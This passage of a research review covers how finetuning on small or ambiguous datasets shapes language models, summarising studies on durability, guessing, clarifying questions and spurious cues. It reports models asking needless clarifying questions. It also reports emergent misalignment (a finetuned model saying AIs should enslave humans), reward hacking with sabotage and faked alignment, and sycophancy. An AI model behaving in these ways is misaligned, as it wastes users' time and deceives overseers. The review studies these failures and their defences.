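Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, combined midtraining with deliberately ambiguous finetuning examples. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules that ignored price or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about one rule or the other. They then finetuned the copies on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same crew. On new cases where the rules led to different crews, the models midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those midtrained on the price rule chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

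Replacing 164 of the finetuning examples (2%) with examples that supported the other rule changed this greatly. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the price-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

Baines and colleagues see this switch as a weakness of midtraining, but a good learner would also switch. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules equally well, so only the 164 give evidence for one rule over the other. For a learner that assumes a 5% error rate, just one of the 164 would outweigh a 9 to 1 preference for the charter. The switch is a problem if the 164 examples are mistakes, because a developer can't count on a large set of documents to outweigh a few errors in the finetuning data. A developer would not have noticed the change in ordinary conversation, because the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter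 about as often as before.

The size of the effect also depended on the finetuning method. In a Gemma 4 model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control when the researchers finetuned on ambiguous demonstrations, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases with no written reasoning.

Finetuning can also weaken what a model learned earlier, even when the finetuning examples don't contradict it. Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about a fictional programming language, then finetuned them on 1,024 examples that used only four of its rules. The largest model's use of four other rules fell from 75% to 50% of test cases, and the smallest model's from 48% to 9%.

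They also repeated Li and colleagues' experiments. In the email-agent test, replacing 2% of the conversations with ones that violated the spec raised Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned actions from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate was 65%, so they gave partial protection. The cheese result replicated less well. Across six models and two values, the documents and chats clearly reinforced each other in only about half of the twelve comparisons.

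### Reasoning that breaks in the next round of training

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they withstand further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, showed this with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights fixed. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, could already solve about 95% of the held-out competition maths problems. Sheikh finetuned it on its own correct solutions to other problems, which taught it nothing new, and varied only how many times each solution appeared in training.

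One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and a second saw 4,480 solutions once. A third visited the same 579 problems about eight times but got a different correct solution on each visit. All received the same number of updates. Sheikh then trained each copy further on material that contained no maths problems of this kind. The table shows the percentage of maths problems solved:

| Solutions in the first stage | Before further training | After one pass of ordinary instructions | After a short, harsher round of instructions | After a harsh round of answers without reasoning |
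|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579, repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Same 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The third copy was trained on as few problems as the first but was not damaged, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. About three passes through the texts did not noticeably damage this model. The effect went in the same direction in every run, but its size varied widely. In the harsher round of instructions, repetition led to a loss of between 13 and 61 extra points.

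The loss took little training to reverse. After the harsher round of instructions, five updates on 160 new maths solutions closed 98% of the gap between the first two copies. Twenty updates on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no maths, worked just as well. The further training had suppressed the ability without erasing it, as one would expect of an ability the model had before finetuning. In a gentler round, Sheikh prevented most of the damage by making 6.25% of each batch original solutions, which reduced the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1.

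The results were different when Sheikh taught the model a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a length limit, which it could do only 0.2% of the time before. The copy trained on repeated solutions reached 38%, compared with 66% for the copy that saw each solution once. The harsher round of instructions then wiped out the skill in all the copies.

If the 272 ambiguous prompts brought out an ability that davinci already had, Sheikh's results suggest that varied prompts would make the improvement last longer, and that a little retraining would restore it if it faded. If the prompts taught something new, varying them may not be enough. Varying them is easy, because a program can generate unlimited new ambiguous prompts. But Sheikh's results come from adapters and mostly from long maths solutions, so they may not hold for full finetuning or for prompts with one-letter answers.

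### Losing the ability to learn from examples

Further training can damage in-context learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) derives this for a simplified transformer that predicts a number from an input x. The correct answer is θ·x plus random noise with variance σ², and each task has its own θ. After pretraining on many tasks, the model can infer a new θ from examples in its prompt, and with enough examples its error comes close to σ², the lowest possible value.

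Lee and colleagues then finetuned the model on one task, with no examples in the prompts. If they let all the attention weights change, the model became as accurate as possible on that task without examples. But with many examples in the prompt, its error on any task θ approached

σ² + θᵀΣθ

where Σ describes how the inputs vary. A model that always answered zero would have the same error. Adding examples now made the model worse, even on the task it had just practised.

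Updating only the value weights during finetuning preserved most of the model's in-context learning, though accuracy was somewhat lower when the prompt contained no examples. The value weights determine what information a transformer takes from earlier positions, while the query and key weights determine which positions it takes information from. Including examples in the finetuning prompts improved in-context learning on the task used for finetuning but weakened it on other tasks. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern on exam questions, although the theory covers only the simplified model.

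Recently acquired skills may be especially vulnerable to further finetuning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.9 between how much post-training had improved a skill and how much ordinary finetuning later reduced it. Scores for following instructions fell by roughly 8 to 15 points, while skills that had hardly changed since pretraining declined very little. The ability to make better use of disambiguating examples, learned from a few hundred prompts at the end of training, would be one of the vulnerable skills.

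### A durability test for ambiguous prompts

Searches in December 2026 found no study that tested whether the gains in in-context learning from training on ambiguous prompts last after further training on something else. Baines and colleagues came closest, but their ambiguous examples taught the model one fixed way of choosing crews, not how to infer a different rule from each prompt.

Such a test would take little compute on an open model. One copy would train on several thousand different ambiguous prompts, once each. Another would train on 272 prompts, repeated until it had received the same number of updates. A third would train on the stricter control prompts, whose instruction names the right feature, and a fourth would skip this stage. The experimenter would then train each copy further in three separate ways, starting each time from that copy's saved weights: ordinary instruction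 tuning, finetuning on one fixed labelling task without examples, and reinforcement learning on maths. Repeating this further training with a few ambiguous prompts mixed in would show whether replay protects the skill.

Before and after each stage, the models would answer tied prompts and prompts with a disambiguating example, using features that appear in none of the training. Let *b* be the amount by which one disambiguating example shifts a model's log odds towards the correct rule, and *b′* the same amount for the copy that skipped the ambiguous prompts. The share of the improvement that survives is

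R = (b_after − b′_after) / (b_before − b′_before)

A value of 1 means that all of it survived, and 0 means that none did.

Accuracy alone could make a new preference look like a loss of skill. Suppose a model starts with no preference between subject and place, and treats one disambiguating example as 19 to 1 evidence for the correct rule, so it gives that rule a probability of 95%. Further training leaves its use of evidence unchanged but gives it a 20 to 1 preference for subject. After the same example, it now gives the correct rule 49% when that rule is place and more than 99% when it is subject. The average falls from 95% to 74%, but R is still 1 if the comparison copy's use of evidence hasn't changed either. The tied prompts would reveal the new preference.

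Repeating the measurements under several system prompts would show whether the skill spreads beyond the context in which it was trained. If R is low, the experimenter could finetune the model briefly on 5 or 20 new ambiguous prompts. If the model relearns the skill much faster than the copy that had never trained on such prompts learns it, that would suggest that the further training had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

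The test would need more prompts than the original experiment, which used 240 per model. At an accuracy of about 80%, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall requires roughly 1,000 prompts per condition. The test would also need several training runs, because the damage in Sheikh's experiments varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated solutions.

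## Unwanted habits that small datasets can teach

Finetuning on a small dataset can teach a model anything the examples have in common, including things its builder never noticed. Tamkin and colleagues did not look for side effects in the finetuned davinci, so any claim that the 272 ambiguous prompts taught it bad habits is an inference. But researchers have observed each of the habits described here in other language models, mostly after finetuning on other data.

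### Guessing when a request is unclear

Every sentence in AmbiBench has one of two letters as its correct label, even the first sentence in a prompt, when nothing indicates which letter is correct. The model can split its probability evenly between the two, but a user who sees only one letter can't tell a guess from a well-founded answer. The training never rewards the model for saying that the task is unclear, so it could teach the model to guess.

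*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports this habit in maths. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 40,000 competition problems that all had an answer. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They tested the trained models on questions that had no answer, such as a problem about consecutive numbers that left out where the numbers began. The models declined at most 16% of these questions, and in eight of the twelve tests they declined 1% or fewer.

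The reward explains why. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so a guess could only help. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned 1. Let *q* be the probability that a problem has no answer and *c* the model's chance of solving it if it has one. Declining earns *q* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*c*, so declining is better when

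q > c / (1 + c)

A model that solves half of the answerable problems should decline when *q* is above one third. If every training problem has an answer, *q* is always 0 and declining is never the better choice.

The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training without and with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Maths word problems | Factual questions | Competition problems |
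|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

Three of the four models learned to decline unanswerable maths problems, and the habit carried over to factual questions. The smallest model hardly changed on maths. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 5 points or less on four of the five test sets and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems. The models learned to decline even though about 13% of the 300 generated problems that Song and colleagues checked by hand did not meet their criteria for an unanswerable problem.

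Reasoning training in general may encourage guessing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is not given. Two models finetuned for reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without that training. They often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. The tested models are now old, but the mechanism would apply to any model whose training rewards only correct answers.

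According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still not state this in their answers. If this is usually true, developers mainly have to bring out an existing ability to recognize unsolvable problems, which should take few examples.

### Learning to ask questions

A clarifying question is more useful to the user than "I don't know", because the user's reply can establish which task they meant. Ordinary preference training may discourage such questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is because raters judge only the next message, and a complete answer that presumes what the user meant looks better to them than a question.

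*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to ask questions that would help it answer a user's request. One model played a user with a detailed personal history, and Mistral 7B, which was not given that history, asked up to three questions about a request such as a book recommendation. GPT-4, which was given the history, wrote an ideal answer. From ten simulated conversations per request, the researchers kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and finetuned Mistral on it. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original model's on 72% of requests. With other models playing the user, the best figures were 65% and 62%.

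Two variants failed in ways that matter for any small dataset. In the first, the researchers finetuned only on the questions, and the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. They prevented this by adding the model's own answers to the training conversations. In the second, they replaced the model's own answers with GPT-4's ideal answers, and the model began to invent details about the user because those answers relied on facts that the conversation had not revealed. The flight recommendations had a similar problem when the training answers were the user's true choices.

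Andukuri and colleagues did not measure how often the model asked unnecessary questions. Every training conversation contained at least one question, so the model got no practice in answering a clear request immediately. This can lead to needless questions, as Google DeepMind's Gemini team saw when their model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

### Useful and needless questions

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, counted both kinds. They took exam questions, removed details needed for the answer, and listed what was missing. The model had three turns, the last of which had to be an answer, and another model played the user and awarded the reward. On the earlier turns, the reward was

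- −2 for answering
- −0.8 for a question about none of the missing details
- 0.8 for a question about some of them
- 1 for a question about all of them.

A correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on such questions from 33% to 62%. Among conversations that ended in an answer, the share in which the model had first obtained every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. It asked another question after it had everything it needed in only 3% of conversations, but that figure covers only requests that were unclear at the start. On a separate test that included clear requests, the share of these that the model answered without asking a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. This may be a drop from eight tasks to five, because the scores on this test are all multiples of 1/17 or 1/8, which suggests that it contained only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones.

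The reward helps explain the fall. Every training question was missing information, so the model always lost 2 points for answering immediately. A second version, trained to correct false claims in the user's question, asked even more questions. In 14% of the conversations with missing details and 46% of those with false claims, it kept asking after it had resolved everything.

Supervised finetuning on similar conversations raised accuracy on questions with missing details to only 43%, and lowered the score on a set of health conversations from 0.53 to 0.25. Reinforcement learning instead raised the health score to 0.61.

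Zhang, Knox and Choi trained Llama 2 7B to choose between asking and answering. They simulated the user's reply and the model's next answer, and favoured answering immediately if that did as well as asking. The model's choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. We can calculate from this figure and the model's overall rate of asking that it asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones. It was better at predicting when its own immediate answer would be right, and a model can reasonably ask for help with a clear question that it cannot answer. However, the simulated user knew the correct answer, so the replies may have contained hints that a real user could not give.

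*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a much better balance. One of its models had an "action accuracy" (apparently how often it chose correctly between answering and asking) of 98% on clear questions and 76% on ambiguous ones. But only 16% of the ambiguous questions ended in a correct answer, so a model also has to learn to use the reply to its clarifying question.

To compare the costs, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests are unclear:

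| Model | Asks when unclear | Asks when clear | Useful questions per 1,000 | Needless questions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | 58% | 53% | 29 | 504 |
| Zhao, Fang and Cheng, before training | 65% | 0% | 32 | 0 |
| Zhao, Fang and Cheng, trained on missing details | 94% | 38% | 47 | 356 |
| Zhao, Fang and Cheng, trained on false claims | 100% | 50% | 50 | 475 |
| *Clarification Is Not Enough* | 76% | 2% | 38 | 22 |

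The table shows that when most requests are clear, a modest rate of needless questions can outweigh a large gain in useful ones. In the third row, training added 15 useful questions and 356 needless ones. The table doesn't rank the methods, because the tests differ.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what an error would cost. If the most likely reading is right with probability *p*, an error costs *L* and a question costs *k*, the model should ask when

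(1 − p) L > k

If an error is ten times as bad as a question, asking is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 0.9. On a tied prompt *p* is 0.5, so asking is worthwhile unless a question is more than half as bad as an error.

Asking better questions does not have to take more computation. In the human study in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the trained assistant produced results closer to the reference than the untrained one did, and used an average of 2,698 tokens instead of 5,563. It also asked fewer yes-or-no questions.

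### Relying on the wrong cue

A model can also resolve an ambiguous task by using a cue the user never intended. Tamkin and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 chose a cloud-storage region partly by the national origin of a person's name. They tested ten White American, ten Indian and ten Greek names. The model switched away from the Japanese region in the examples far more often with White American names than with Indian or Greek ones, usually to a region in the US or Europe. Two customers with the same request could therefore have their data stored on different continents because of their names. An employee might not notice this in a long command with many settings.

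Adding one more example corrected this, but the reported correction covers only names from the same group as the example. An example with a Greek name may not correct it for Indian names.

This case involved only prompting. Finetuning could plausibly make such a habit permanent, though this is an inference. If names and regions went together throughout a finetuning dataset, the model could learn the connection in its weights and apply it in prompts that contained no Japanese names. Tamkin and colleagues suggest using finetuning to teach a model the opposite, that a name should not affect the task. The dataset would have to include some tasks in which names do matter, such as sorting them by language, or the model might learn to ignore names everywhere.

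Researchers have observed that reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models, can rely on the wrong cues after finetuning. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) finetuned versions of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, to judge which of two answers better follows an instruction. They tested the models on 69 distribution shifts, each made up of a training dataset with one kind of instruction and a test dataset with another.

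A LLaMA-30B reward model finetuned only on Python programming picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But a good answer to an ordinary instruction usually also resembles what a sensible person would write online, so the training data did not show which of the two properties to reward. Clymer and colleagues wrote test items in which the properties conflict. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though capitals would earn $100. A person might use capitals to get the money, which would violate the instruction. The reward models often failed on items like this.

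They generally preferred answers with low perplexity, meaning text that the model can easily predict. This partly explains why they did so well on unrelated subjects. The researchers interpret the result as a preference for personas that resemble internet text over following instructions.

To check that such failures did not just reflect a lack of ability, they compared two accuracies:

elicitation = S / T

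*S* is the accuracy on the new kind of instruction after finetuning on the old kind, and *T* is roughly the best accuracy the model reaches when it can also learn from the new kind. If *S* is 45% and *T* is 90%, the model reaches only half the accuracy it is capable of. On 6 of the 15 hardest shifts, even methods that worked directly on the model's internal representations performed at about chance or worse. These are small models from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about today's evaluators. The test design is still useful, because ordinary held-out questions would have shown only the 84%.

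### Goblins outside their persona

Habits can also spread to situations where the training never rewarded them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case in ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI later found that the words were concentrated in answers from "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

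The habit came from a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers then went into later finetuning data, which could reinforce the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

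This was a large reinforcement learning programme, so it doesn't show that a few hundred examples would have the same effect. But Zhao and colleagues reproduced the spread in small models with ordinary finetuning, and found that it depended heavily on the system prompt used in training. The feedback loop is especially dangerous for builders who generate new examples with a model they have finetuned.

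### Emergent misalignment

A more serious kind of spreading is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data leads to broad misbehaviour. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

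The training data fit at least two explanations, "write insecure code" and "be harmful to people". In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which gave the model a harmless explanation for the flaws. The answers were the same as in the original data, but the broad misalignment did not appear.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why bad behaviour spreads beyond the topic of the training data. Turner and colleagues finetuned models on bad medical advice, and produced a version that was bad only at medicine by penalising changes in its behaviour on other topics. The version that became bad more broadly fitted the training data better for the same size of change to the weights, and random disturbances damaged it less. On this view, training finds the broad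 solution first because it needs a smaller change to the weights. This resembles the theory of Anguita and colleagues, in which features that were important in pretraining are easy to reuse. Pretraining data contains many malicious characters, but probably few whose only fault is giving bad medical advice.

Zhao and colleagues cite related results. In one, a model that learned to cheat on its rewards during realistic reinforcement learning also committed sabotage and pretended to be better aligned than it was. In another, finetuning on harmless data weakened the effects of a model's safety training.

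The AmbiBench sentences about hawks and hikers contain nothing harmful, so training on them is unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. The risk would be higher for ambiguous examples from real work, where some answers may contain insecure code or bad advice that nobody has noticed.

### Inoculation prompting

The computer security class suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the builder leaves a flawed answer in the data but changes the training prompt to ask for the flaw. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four kinds of supervised finetuning. In one, the example solutions passed a program's tests by cheating, so the researchers added an instruction to cheat, such as by hard-coding the solution. Another used maths data in which the user's answer was always correct. Zhao and colleagues later reused this data to study sycophancy.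 In the final test, the researchers left the added instruction out of the users' prompts.

The models learned much less of the unwanted behaviour but nearly as much of the skill. Inoculation also worked better than changing only the prompt used after training. Irrelevant changes to the training prompt had a much smaller effect, so the request for the behaviour matters.

Wichers and colleagues explain that a model which already cheats when asked doesn't have to change to fit the data. An invented example using Bayes' rule illustrates this. Before training, "always cheats" has a probability of 0.01, "cheats only when asked" 0.60, and "never cheats" 0.39. If the prompts don't ask for cheating, only the first explanation fits the examples, and its probability rises to 1. If they do ask, the first two fit, and "always cheats" has a probability of 0.01 / 0.61, or less than 2%. Inoculation thus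 deliberately makes the data ambiguous and relies on the model's prior to favor the harmless explanation.

This account also fits their finding that prompts generally worked better as inoculations the more strongly they made the original model misbehave. A builder can therefore compare prompts before any finetuning. The relationship is noisy, though, and some prompts also worked on a base model that did not follow them at first.

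The main limit of inoculation is that developers have to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance. OpenAI could not have inoculated its models against mentioning goblins, because nobody knew that the reward favoured it. Inoculation also sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it sometimes became less effective with more passes through the data.

Inoculation prompting may also work less well in reinforcement learning. In the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, it only partly reduced hacking, the size of the reduction varied widely between runs, and accuracy stayed at 38–40%, about the same as before training. Persona-preserving regularization did much better and didn't require anyone to name the exploit. Wichers and colleagues mention other work in which inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking, so the result may depend on the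 setup.

### Checks before and after training

A dataset builder can check for many of these problems before training, starting with whether the features are balanced. AmbiBench chooses each feature's value at random with equal probability, but chance can still produce an imbalance in a small set. With 68 prompts per task, the share in which animals get the letter X will fall between 38% and 62% about 95% of the time. A builder who checks 20 such features should expect to find one outside that range. Using each value in exactly the same number of prompts is safer.

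Less obvious shortcuts can be found by training a simple classifier to predict the correct label, or the intended feature, from things that should be irrelevant, such as prompt length, layout or people's names. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on held-out prompts, the language model could learn the same shortcut.

Balance checks cannot detect a problem with something that is the same in every item. All 272 ambiguous prompts left out the category, gave two letters as options and required an answer. The builder should list what all the items have in common and vary anything the model should not learn to rely on. For example, if the instruction in the first line named the feature in half of the prompts, a model that ignored that line would lose accuracy.

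Unanswerable items need the same care, because a tied set of examples does not make every new sentence unclear. These four cases use sentences of the kind found in AmbiBench:

| Labelled examples | New sentence | Correct response | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk in the canyon: X. Director in the museum: Y | The duck is in the marsh | X | Asking when both rules agree |
| The same two | The hiker is in the meadow | Ask whether the subject or the place matters | Guessing |
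| The same two, plus hiker in the meadow: X | The bear is in the theatre | Y | Ignoring the disambiguating example |
| The same two, plus hiker in the meadow: Y | The bear is in the theatre | X | Always preferring place |

A training set should contain all four, with the rules and letters varied. The right share of prompts that call for a question is uncertain. A share of 10% worked for Song and colleagues, but that gave them about 4,000 such problems, and it would give only 27 in a set of 272 prompts. After training, the builder should report separately how often the model asks about unclear requests and about clear ones, since a single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a model always asks.

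The most informative tests use disambiguating examples from outside the training templates. They could replace the two letters with words, use requests from ordinary work, or offer three plausible rules instead of two. They should also include cases where the intended rule conflicts with an attractive wrong one, as the $100 items do. For the storage commands, the builder could send the same request with names of different origins and compare the regions. Telling a 10% rate from a 30% rate takes about 60 requests per group.

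Finally, the builder can give the original and the finetuned model the same few hundred unrelated questions, under several system prompts, and compare the answers. Counting which words have become more common could reveal something like the goblins even if no one suspected it, and a person or another model can check for harmful answers. If the finetuned model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, but rarer problems need larger samples.
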